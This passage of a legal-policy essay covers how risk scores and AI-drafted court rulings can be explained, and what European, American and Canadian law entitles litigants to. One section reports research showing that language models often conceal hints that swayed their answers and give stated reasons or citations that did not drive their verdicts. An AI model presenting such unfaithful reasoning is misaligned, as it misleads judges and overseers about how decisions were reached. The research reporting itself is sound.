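Now suppose that the court cancelled the June hearing and a clerk recorded it as an absence. The specific explanation lists the June date, so the defendant can see the mistake and dispute it. The counterfactual shows that his score would drop to 3 without that date, so the dispute is worth having. The general explanation is less useful. He remembers missing only one hearing, so he can use it to work out that he should have 3 points. Since the court has labelled him "high", he can tell that something on his record is wrong, but not what it is.

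He might instead object that a court shouldn't hold his youth against him, a view many judges in Virginia seem to share. The counterfactual about missed dates won't help, because it never mentions age. The comparison with a 30-year-old is even worse for him, since it lets the court answer, correctly, that his age made no difference in his case. But a 22-year-old with one missed date and a pending charge scores 4 and would drop to 3 on his 23rd birthday, so his age alone makes him "high". Only the general explanation shows that such people exist, so a lawyer needs it to challenge the use of age.

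Whoever chooses the counterfactual can influence the argument without saying anything false. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make this point about any explanation that highlights some features and leaves out others. For example, a supplier who would rather not discuss age can talk about missed court dates. If the supplier answers enough questions about different inputs, the defendant can reconstruct the whole model, which a company with a trade secret wants to avoid. A court that owns its scoring table has no trade secret to protect and can publish the table.

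Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that American lenders have had to give rejected applicants for decades. Lenders usually give no more than four. One officially suggested method is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. This method can identify a factor that counted heavily against someone even if changing it wouldn't have been enough to change the decision, so it comes closer than a counterfactual does to justifying the decision. But the stated reasons are vague, since a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

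Much of the enthusiasm for counterfactuals comes from lending, where they also serve as advice. That advice can fail even in lending. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who is told he needs a higher income, finds a better-paid job, and is refused again because he has just started it. In a bail case, there is hardly any advice to give. The defendant can't go back and attend the hearing in March, and he won't turn 30 for another eight years, but he can contest the record or the rule.

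Sometimes no single correction changes the result. If the record showed three missed dates and one was wrong, removing it would still leave him with 5 points, because the table counts only two. The same is true of each date, so testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them mattered, although together they supply 4 of his 5 points. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that an explanation can be faithful to the rules and still give a person no way to change the result, because fixing one of several independent grounds for refusal changes nothing. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds more generally that short explanations in terms of necessary reasons don't always exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. A court can list every combination of three inputs, but with three hundred inputs somebody has to choose which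 combinations to show.

### Explaining a model after the fact

Suppose the court replaces the table with a model that combines hundreds of inputs in thousands of small decision trees. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic from post-hoc methods of explanation. Intrinsic methods trace the path through a simple model from input to output. When the path is too complex to trace, engineers use post-hoc (after-the-fact) methods, which study the model from outside.

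The best-known method is LIME. It takes the defendant's data and makes many copies with small changes, such as a different age or one more missed date. It runs the model on every copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores. The factors with the largest weights become the explanation. The weighted sum is a separate, simpler model that behaves much like the original for people who resemble this defendant.

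The small bail table shows how this could mislead someone who wasn't allowed to see the table. For the defendant with three recorded missed dates, a method that makes only small changes will try copies of his record with two, three and four missed dates. All of them get the same score, so missed dates receive a weight of zero, and the method's explanation is his age. This is accurate about small changes to his record, but a lawyer who relied on it would overlook the source of most of his points.

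Different simple models can fit the same complicated one about equally well. Metikoš and Van Domselaar call this the Rashomon effect, in which one opaque model yields several plausible explanations that contradict each other. Two experts could then in good faith give a court opposite accounts of the same score.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the system did, and plausible if it is only a convincing story about what the system did. Rudin illustrates the difference with a tool that predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the American data she has worked with. A researcher could build a simplified copy that predicts from race and usually gives the same answer as the tool. The copy would suggest that the tool predicts an arrest because the defendant is black. This explanation would fit the predictions well but be false about how the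 tool produced them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Even if she is right, COMPAS may still raise more false alarms about one group than another.

Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful copy would be as complicated as the original or, if it were simple, would make the original unnecessary. The argument is convincing for simplified copies. If a copy agrees with the tool 90 per cent of the time, a defendant can't know whether his case is in the other 10 per cent. But the argument is too strong as a claim about every explanation. The statement that he would score 3 with one missed date is exactly true and doesn't copy the table. The problem with such statements is that they leave out so much.

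Faithful explanations can also be useless as reasons. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, 2026) trained a small language model to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two after-the-fact methods to pick out the passages behind each prediction. To test faithfulness, they showed the model only those passages, which should leave its confidence about the same, and then only the rest of the text, which should lower it. The better method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on these tests, where 1 is best and passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45.

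A legal expert then read the chosen passages from ten cases. In seven of them, the passages chosen by the better method neither supported the finding of a violation nor were enough to reach it. With the other method, this was true in nine. Many passages were fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on". This evidence is limited to one expert and ten cases, and a different test of faithfulness reversed the ranking of the two methods. But if the scores are even roughly right, the model's predictions depended on text that no judge could cite as a reason.

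### Reasons that a language model writes itself

Language models can supply reasons in good prose, but those reasons may not explain how they reached their answers. Many models now generate a long "thinking" text before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls such reasoning faithful if the question influences the answer through the written reasoning. If the question leads to the answer by a shortcut that bypasses this reasoning, the text may still look sensible and match the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model got there.

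Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by planting a hint. For example, they ask a multiple-choice question, add that a professor believes the answer is B, and see whether the model switches to B. If it does, they check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size.

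The visible answer leaves out more than the thinking text does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 per cent of them, the thinking text contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8 per cent, neither contained such words. One of OpenAI's open models followed a hint in 819 cases and never mentioned it in the answer, although 93 per cent of its thinking texts did.

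These figures are rough. Young counted keywords, including some that a long text might contain anyway, such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent". He also reports that the measuring method can shift the results by up to 30 percentage points. A science quiz with planted hints is very different from a deposit dispute, but a court file could also contain a hint. If a clerk had left a note in the tenant's file that the landlord usually wins these disputes, a model might follow the note but write four pages about the invoice, and a judge who read only the draft would never learn of the note.

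In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open-weight models to decide legal questions and name the authority they relied on. They then kept the facts and changed the authority, for instance by asking whether the same events violated the right to private life or the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in at least two-thirds of their answers, and in some tests in all of them. Their verdicts changed much less reliably, in 30 to 77 per cent of cases in the tests based on court decisions from Strasbourg and the US Supreme Court.

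A verdict can properly stay the same, because the same events may violate both rights or neither. The clearest result therefore comes from a test on confidentiality agreements, where the researchers could pick out cases in which the two correct answers differed. A model that applied the relevant clause correctly would have changed its verdict in all of these cases, but the models did so in only 50 to 67 per cent of them. Some of the failures may have been ordinary mistakes rather than signs that the model had ignored the clause, since these models were right only 58 to 77 per cent of the time on the full test. Each model also faced just twelve such cases, and all the models were much smaller than the best commercial ones. Still, the failures were frequent enough to show that a correct citation is weak evidence that the cited rule affected the outcome.

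*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises research in which models trained to reason were more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. At other times it can be "performative", with the model generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. If this holds for rulings, the written reasons would more reliably show how the model reached its answer in difficult cases than in routine ones, which are mostly what courts want drafting tools for.

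A draft ruling's reasons are therefore best treated as a proposed justification. The small-claims judge can check them against the file and the law, as she would check a lawyer's argument, and adopt them if they are sound. But she can't learn from them why the model chose 1,200 euros. Asking the model wouldn't help much, because she would get a second text that needs checking. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model generates an account of its own answer by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer.

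Running the model again with an altered file is more informative. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If the draft cites the landlord's invoice as decisive, someone could remove the invoice and request a new draft. If the new draft also awards 1,200 euros, the invoice was probably not the reason for the award. The models that Sadhu and colleagues tested changed their verdict in 14 to 23 per cent of cases when only the wording of the question changed, so a court would need many runs to separate the effect of the invoice from that kind of instability.

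Human judges also write reasons that leave out what influenced them. In an experiment, sympathy swayed some judges, who would be unlikely to cite it in a written judgment. A judge's reasons therefore may not reflect what actually influenced the decision either, though a judge who has assessed the case at least believes them.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin's answer to unfaithful explanations is to stop using models that need them. In high-stakes decisions she wants interpretable models, which people can follow directly because their designers have limited their form. One way to build them is to search for the model *f* that minimises

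(share of wrong predictions) + *λ* × (size of *f*),

where size can mean the number of rules. With *λ* at 0.01, an extra rule earns its place only if it cuts the errors by at least 1 percentage point.

Applied to data from Broward County, Florida, this approach produced a model with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that this model is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

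A model with more factors is more prone to error because people type the factors in. If they make a mistake in 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for the three entries in the bail table. People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

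Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, governments should forbid black boxes whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require suppliers to report how accurate interpretable models are for the same task. The usual defence of secrecy, that people would otherwise manipulate their scores, is not strong for bail, because the main way for defendants to improve their entry for missed court dates is to attend their hearings.

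The obvious objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. Douglas assumes that more complex models tend to be more accurate, while Metikoš and Van Domselaar think that simpler models are only sometimes less accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, by which she means that it isn't inevitable, particularly when the data consist of a limited number of meaningful facts such as age and convictions. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more.

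Her comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because she says that COMPAS is not a product of machine learning and would be interpretable if it were public. Three rules can match it, so its secrecy and 130 questions don't make it more accurate, which a court should know before it pays for a licence. But the comparison doesn't show that a more complex model couldn't do better. The other studies she cites are more relevant, because they found that interpretable and standard machine learning predict reoffending about equally well across many definitions and types of crime. So she is probably right about risk scores, or close enough that a supplier who claims otherwise should have to prove it.

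A simple table can still be inaccurate, however. Rudin warns that rounding the weights from a logistic regression, as the designers of the Public Safety Assessment apparently did, tends not to produce accurate models. Building a better table requires difficult computation and expertise in the field, and a company can't easily charge for each use of a three-line model that anyone can copy. If the Public Safety Assessment predicts badly, that is a reason to build a better table before concluding that the court needs a black box.

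A readable rule can still be unfair. The Florida model predicts that every man aged 18 to 20 will be arrested, including those who have never been in trouble. Many people would find that indefensible, but they can object after reading one line, and a defendant's lawyer can raise the same objection in a ten-minute hearing.

None of this applies easily to draft rulings. Rudin was writing in 2018, mainly about predictions from tables of data, and she accepts that complex models have brought large gains for images. They have clearly done so for text too, and a list of three rules cannot process a sixty-page file. Metikoš and Van Domselaar observe that a duty to use interpretable models could rule out language models in legal proceedings altogether.

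A court could still make part of the work readable. In *Lie to Me*, Young mentions a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, which is then run to produce the answer. The program's steps are therefore the ones that produced the answer, but the method works only for questions that can be put into code. Suppose the landlord may claim only the remaining value of the worktop, which cost 1,200 euros, lasts 15 years and was 10 years old. A short program can show everyone why he gets 400 euros. But code cannot calculate whether the burn was there before the tenant moved in, and if a language model answers that from the file, its answer is as hard to explain as before.

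## Legal rights to an explanation

A court could print its points table on the back of every bail form and disclose in a ruling that a language model drafted it. To work out whether it must do either, litigants have to piece together fair-trial rights, data-protection law, the AI Act and, in the United States, the constitutional guarantee of due process. Of these, only the AI Act was written with judges' software in mind, and litigants can't yet use its right to an explanation against a court.

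### Reasons for the judgment

The European Court of Human Rights derives a duty to give reasons from the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, although the article doesn't mention reasons. The CJEU derives the same duty from Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A court must give its legal reasons whether or not it used AI.

A court has to answer only the arguments that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to end a lease, and the tenant argued that the claim had been filed too late. An appeal court ended the lease without mentioning this argument. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because nobody could tell whether the judges had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

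Courts can often meet their duty to explain judgments with very little text. An appeal court may adopt the lower court's reasons, as the Strasbourg court accepted in *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999). A jury may convict without giving reasons if the accused can understand the verdict from the charges and the questions the jury answered. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the questions were too vague for that, so the Strasbourg court ruled for the defendant.

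The European Court of Human Rights rarely examines whether a national court's reasons are good. It intervenes when they are arbitrary or plainly unreasonable, and otherwise leaves mistakes of fact and law to national appeals. A language model can address every argument in the file in seconds, so a court that signs a model's drafts may satisfy the Article 6 duty to give reasons more easily than a judge who writes short rulings herself. That duty covers only the legal reasons for the judgment, so it doesn't obviously entitle anyone to learn how a tool produced its output.

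People in custody have a stronger claim under Article 5, which protects liberty. In *Buzadji v. Moldova* (2016), the Strasbourg court held that judges must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons from the first decision to detain someone before trial, and it has repeatedly rejected stock phrases. A judge who wrote only that the tool had rated a man "high risk" would probably not meet this standard, because the label contains nothing specific to his case that he could contest.

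### Material the parties never saw

Article 6 also gives litigants a right to adversarial proceedings. As Metikoš and Van Domselaar explain, this requires judges to disclose the relevant documents they hold, including material they found themselves. In *Krčmář v. Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that proceedings were unfair because the Czech Constitutional Court had relied on documents that it had gathered on its own initiative and not shown to the parties.

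A risk score fits this rule well. It is information about the defendant from outside the courtroom, and he may be able to show that it is wrong. The rule also fits the solar panel figures that a Dutch judge obtained from ChatGPT.

A right to an explanation is harder to apply to a draft judgment. French courts let one judge prepare a draft for the others, and in *Marc-Antoine v. France* (2013) the Strasbourg court treated such a draft as an internal working document that the parties had no right to see. A court could use the same reasoning to withhold a draft written by an AI model, since that draft is supposed to contain nothing that isn't already in the file. The comparison is imperfect because a member of the court wrote the French draft, whereas a company built the model and may have influenced what it writes.

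The European Court of Human Rights' closest ruling on data that a defendant can't inspect is *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, largely because intelligence data indicated that he had used the messaging app ByLock. They didn't give him the raw data or properly answer his arguments about its reliability. The European court accepted that a state may have grounds to withhold data, but found the trial unfair because the Turkish courts hadn't made up for the disadvantage to the defence. A defendant could use this reasoning to challenge a secret risk score, although the ByLock data was evidence of a past act and a risk score is a prediction.

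A litigant who used Article 6 to demand an explanation of a court's AI tool would be the first to test that argument. In December 2025, Metikoš and Van Domselaar found no case law on what Article 6 requires when judges use AI. The Italian and South African rulings of 2026 addressed who had made the decision and whether false citations mattered, but not what a court must explain about its tool.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

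For years, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Only recital 71 mentions one, and the safeguards listed in Article 22 don't include it. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that this meant a general description of the system, which a company could give before making any decision. Others, including Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, and that people can hardly contest a decision they don't understand.

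The Court of Justice of the European Union largely sided with the second group in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

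An Austrian court decided in October 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, but the city refused because it thought the agency had explained enough. She went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient explanation would contain. He wanted the agency to give CK the data it had used, the formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted it to give her a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

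The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Providing a complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people wouldn't understand either. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex.

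The Court didn't adopt the expert's list. It suggested that the Austrian court might find it enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation is easy to understand, but it lets the company choose which factors to mention. When the formula is a short points table, the expert's list would be better because the formula itself is the simplest explanation. The Court objected to complex formulas, so its ruling probably doesn't stop anyone from asking for a simple one.

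The words "actually applied" matter more, because they suggest that an explanation must be faithful to how the system worked, not just plausible. The Court also held that the agency must explain any difference between its real profile of CK and the one it had shown her. A company that uses a simple scoring formula can meet this standard, but it is much less clear how anyone could meet it for a ruling that a language model wrote, because the model's own account of its reasons may be false.

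Even the minimum requirement is somewhat uncertain. At one point the judgment requires only that the person can understand which of her data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but it seems closer to the rest of the judgment, since a list of inputs alone wouldn't explain a result.

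### Who may look at a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law, as a general rule, denied access to information that would reveal one. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this kind of blanket exclusion. The company must give the information it claims is secret to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see, though it should not withhold everything.

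Having a judge study a formula in private is better than taking a company's word that it can't say more, but the person who most wants to find a mistake may be absent. The judge hears from the company what the formula means and may have no expert of her own. EU law is stricter in lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, where a court that restricts access must still admit at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The CJEU didn't extend that guarantee to people scored by a secret formula, though a national court could choose to apply it.

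The procedure is also slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had first won, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Such a delay is more serious for someone in custody, who needs an answer before his hearing, than for CK, who wanted a phone contract.

### Why the GDPR rarely reaches a court

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. A judgment signed by a judge normally falls outside this category, so Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that the right would help only people before "robot judges". A litigant could argue that the score had played the determining role, as in *SCHUFA*, or that the judge had signed without reading. But he would need evidence for one of these claims before he could demand the explanation, and he would hope to find that evidence in the explanation itself.

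A person affected by a court decision keeps the ordinary right to get a copy of their personal data and correct errors in it, however the decision was made. But the GDPR allows states to restrict this right to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

In criminal cases, the Law Enforcement Directive gives people weaker rights than the GDPR does. It grants them access to their data and to what is known about its origin, but omits the GDPR's reference to the logic involved in automated decisions. Like the GDPR, it mentions an explanation only in a recital. Where the data is in a judgment or a criminal case file, member states may leave even this access to their rules of criminal procedure.

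Another EU law, the 2012 directive on the right to information in criminal proceedings, may be more useful to a detained person. Article 7 requires the authorities to give an arrested person, or his lawyer, the documents about his case that are essential to challenging his detention. If a score was a main ground for detention, his own score sheet should count as one of these documents. The evidence behind the tool's weights is less likely to count, because it concerns the tool and not him.

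In *X and Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022), the CJEU broadly interpreted the rule that data-protection authorities can't supervise courts' judicial work. A Dutch court had let a journalist see documents from a case, and a party complained to the Dutch data-protection authority. The CJEU agreed with the authority that it had no power to act, because a court's decisions about what to show the press are part of its judicial work. A court's use of a drafting tool in a live case would surely be part of it too. If the tool's supplier claimed a trade secret, only a court could weigh that claim, and it would have to do so in a case against another court.

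### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act contains the only right to an explanation that clearly covers tools which assist a judge. Metikoš and Van Domselaar note that it was a late addition during the legislative process. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, here the court, for an explanation if several conditions are met:

- The deployer took a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
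- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on her own view, so she doesn't have to prove a violation first. The phrase "on the basis of" is narrower than it looks, since Recital 171 describes decisions based "mainly" on the output. That might exclude a decision by a judge who read the file and used the draft only as a starting point.

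She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. A reasoned judgment should already contain the main elements. The explanation of the system's role is new, so the court would have to tell her that a model wrote the draft and what the judge did with it. It is unsettled whether the court must also explain why the model arrived at 1,200 euros. The recital requires an explanation that lets people exercise their rights, which supports including this. But the text of the article refers to the system's role and doesn't mention its logic, and a court can't give a faithful account of how a language model reached its output.

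National or EU law can make exceptions to the article. The article also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person with a claim to an explanation under the GDPR would have to use the GDPR instead. This restriction doesn't affect most AI-assisted judgments, because the GDPR's right doesn't cover them.

A court that ignores a request for an explanation risks little. The Act's fines of up to 15 million euros don't apply to breaches of Article 86, although states may add penalties of their own. The Act as amended this summer, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, also includes the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. These authorities may not interfere with judicial work, so a complaint about a court would probably have no effect.

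### Whether the right already applies

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, but it defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. This may mean that a litigant can already demand an explanation.

But the right covers only high-risk systems. Article 6, in Section 1 of Chapter III, makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, and it doesn't apply to them until 2 December 2027. A litigant could argue that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the delay doesn't cover the annex. This reading is possible, but it makes the word "high-risk" redundant.

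The exemption for systems already on the market, in the new Article 111(2), makes that reply very hard to defend. It applies to the whole Act except the bans, not only to Chapter III, so it seems to cover Article 86 too.

Article 86 is in force, but a litigant can't yet rely on it against a court tool. The right will apply from the start to tools released after 2 December 2027. For a tool that courts use today, it may not apply until August 2030 unless the supplier redesigns the tool. No court has confirmed this reading, but both provisions support it.

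Article 26 will require courts to inform people when a high-risk system has helped to make a decision about them. This duty is also delayed because it is in Section 3 of Chapter III, so people are less likely to find out that they have something to ask about.

### The label on AI-written text

Article 50(4) of the AI Act now requires deployers to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Article 50 became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, with a delay only for providers' duty to mark synthetic content.

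Some judgments might qualify, such as a supreme court's ruling on abortion or a decision that affects thousands of tenants by settling what their landlords may deduct. Most small-claims rulings wouldn't, because courts write them to settle a dispute between two parties and often don't publish them.

Even for a published judgment, the duty to disclose AI use disappears if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The court is responsible for every judgment it issues, so the duty depends on the review. The Act doesn't settle whether correcting the spelling is enough. If a judge has checked the draft thoroughly, the court need not tell the parties that it used AI. Otherwise it must disclose the use, but few courts will volunteer this because they would be admitting that nobody had checked the ruling.

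### *State v. Loomis*

American law has no counterpart to Article 86. Defendants who want to know how a score was calculated usually rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair proceedings, but the defendant in the leading case lost.

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk of reoffending. The judge referred to the scores when he refused probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated the weight it gave each factor as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how the scores had been calculated.

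Loomis argued that this violated due process because he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret method, because the scores described groups although he had a right to an individualized sentence, and because COMPAS took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the scores and could check the answers and public records that went into them. It also accepted that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that the judge had enough other reasons for the sentence. The judge had said, when he refused Loomis a new sentencing hearing, that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

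The court did limit what judges may do with such scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether he can safely stay in the community. The judge must state other factors that support the sentence by themselves. Any report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings:

- The company's trade secret prevents disclosure of how it weighs the factors.
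- The scores rest on data about groups and can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies suggest that COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares people with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Its makers developed it for decisions by the prison service after sentencing.

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* note objected that the warnings urge judges to be careful but don't indicate how careful. A judge who learns that some studies found a racial disparity doesn't learn how large it was or whether it affects the person in front of her. The warning about the trade secret is even odder, because it informs her that she can't evaluate what she is about to read. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS at the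 hearing. The court had also refused to let COMPAS's developer file a brief.

The court's main argument, that Loomis could check his own answers, is only partly right. Checking them would have shown him a wrong date or a conviction that wasn't his, but not whether the tool had given a correct answer too much weight. A defendant can't argue that his age should count for less if he doesn't know that it affects his score.

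### Laws and rulings that opened the algorithm

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. Since then, several American courts and at least one legislature have been less willing to protect secrecy.

The Kansas Court of Appeals held in *State v. Walls* (2017) that a man on probation was entitled to see his complete risk assessment, after a lower court had let him see only a summary. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeal court gave a murder defendant's experts access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked him to DNA evidence, on condition that they keep the code confidential. In *Flores v. Stanford* (2021), a lawsuit against New York's parole board, a federal court in the state ordered the maker of COMPAS to hand over data about the tool under a confidentiality order.

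Such orders answer the usual argument for secrecy quite well. Companies fear that competitors will learn their secrets, and the orders bar the defence expert from sharing what he learns. The law professor Rebecca Wexler has argued along these lines that criminal courts shouldn't recognise a special privilege for trade secrets at all. But many defendants can't afford an expert. A murder defendant may get funds for one to read source code, but someone with a ten-minute bail hearing won't, and the hearing would be too short for a review anyway.

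A 2019 Idaho statute requires everything used to build or test a pretrial risk tool to be open to public inspection. Defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own scores, and nobody may invoke a trade secret to stop them. Because a university or newspaper can examine the tool itself, a defendant's lawyer only has to check the client's score sheet. The only apparent drawback for courts is that they can't buy tools from companies that won't accept the rule.

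### Canada's duty to check the tool

An explanation helps only if someone can act on it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada put the main burden on the prison service, which had to take reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five tools that the service used to assess his psychopathy and his risk of reoffending. He knew which tools they were. He argued that researchers had developed them mostly with non-Indigenous people and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous prisoners.

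A statute requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The majority held that this duty covers the tools' results and that the service had breached it. The service had known of the concern since 2000 and had kept using the tools without doing research to settle it. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, and the Court didn't find that the tools were biased.

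When Loomis raised a similar doubt about Wisconsin's population, the court responded by requiring a written warning about the tool. Ewert won a declaration that the institution had to do the research or stop relying on the tools. That remedy is better for most prisoners, because few could have commissioned a validation study even if they had the full formula. But the ruling rests on a statute about prisons, so it places no equivalent duty on Canadian bail courts.

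### What the man and the tenant could demand

If the man accused of burglary lives in an EU country, his best claims come from the rules on detention. The judge must give him reasons beyond the words "high risk", and his lawyer can ask for the score sheet as a document essential to challenging the detention. The sheet would show two points for the missed hearing, so the lawyer would know why the hospital matters. Data-protection law adds little. He can have errors in his record corrected, but the record is accurate, since he did miss the hearing. To get an explanation under the GDPR's reasoning, he would have to show that the table had in effect determined the decision, and the GDPR doesn't govern criminal courts anyway. Article 86 can't help him before December 2027 and may not help him afterwards, because a table that officials drew up by hand may not be an AI system.

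In Wisconsin, the defendant might get warnings about the tool's limits, although *Loomis* concerned the use of COMPAS in sentencing, not a simple table in a bail hearing. The warnings would not mention the two points. In Idaho, he could see the whole calculation, including the six-point threshold he only just reached. The Idaho statute fits his situation well, provided that his lawyer gets the sheet before the ten minutes begin.

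The tenant has a good claim that doesn't depend on the software. If she argued that the burn was there when she moved in and pointed to her photograph, the ruling fails to address an argument that could decide the case, which is the defect in *Ruiz Torija*. She would raise this on appeal first, and the Strasbourg court might decline to hear a dispute over 1,200 euros, since it can reject cases in which the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage. The claim is also fragile, because one more sentence from the model, saying that the photograph doesn't prove when the burn occurred, would have answered her argument and probably satisfied Article 6, even though no judge had looked at the photograph.

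Her claim under the GDPR is strong in theory, because nobody assessed her case before the order took effect. She could ask the court which of her data the model used and how it arrived at the sum. The court would answer that a judge signed the ruling, and she has no evidence to rebut that. She won't learn of the draft through Article 50(4) either, since the court probably never published the ruling to inform the public and would in any case claim that the judge had reviewed it. When Article 86 begins to cover the court's drafting tool, she will be able to ask what part it played, but she will have no reason to ask until the duty to inform her also takes effect.

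## How much judges should disclose and explain

The tenant can't ask about a draft she doesn't know exists, so the simplest remedy may be to require the judge to disclose it in the ruling. Victoria Hendrickx, a legal researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, has proposed a much broader duty, under which judges who rely on AI would have to describe what they did with the tool and how it works.

### Hendrickx's list

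Hendrickx calls the first part of her proposal "pragmatic reasons". Judges would disclose that they used a tool, which version it was, its known weaknesses, at what stage they used it and why they chose it. They would also state what they took from the output, whether it changed their first view of the case, how they checked it, and whether they had been trained to use such tools. If the tool generates text, they would mark the passages that rely on it and disclose the prompts they typed.

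The second part, "technical reasons", concerns the system itself. Hendrickx wants at least a general explanation of matters such as design, training and performance in every case, and a specific explanation where necessary.

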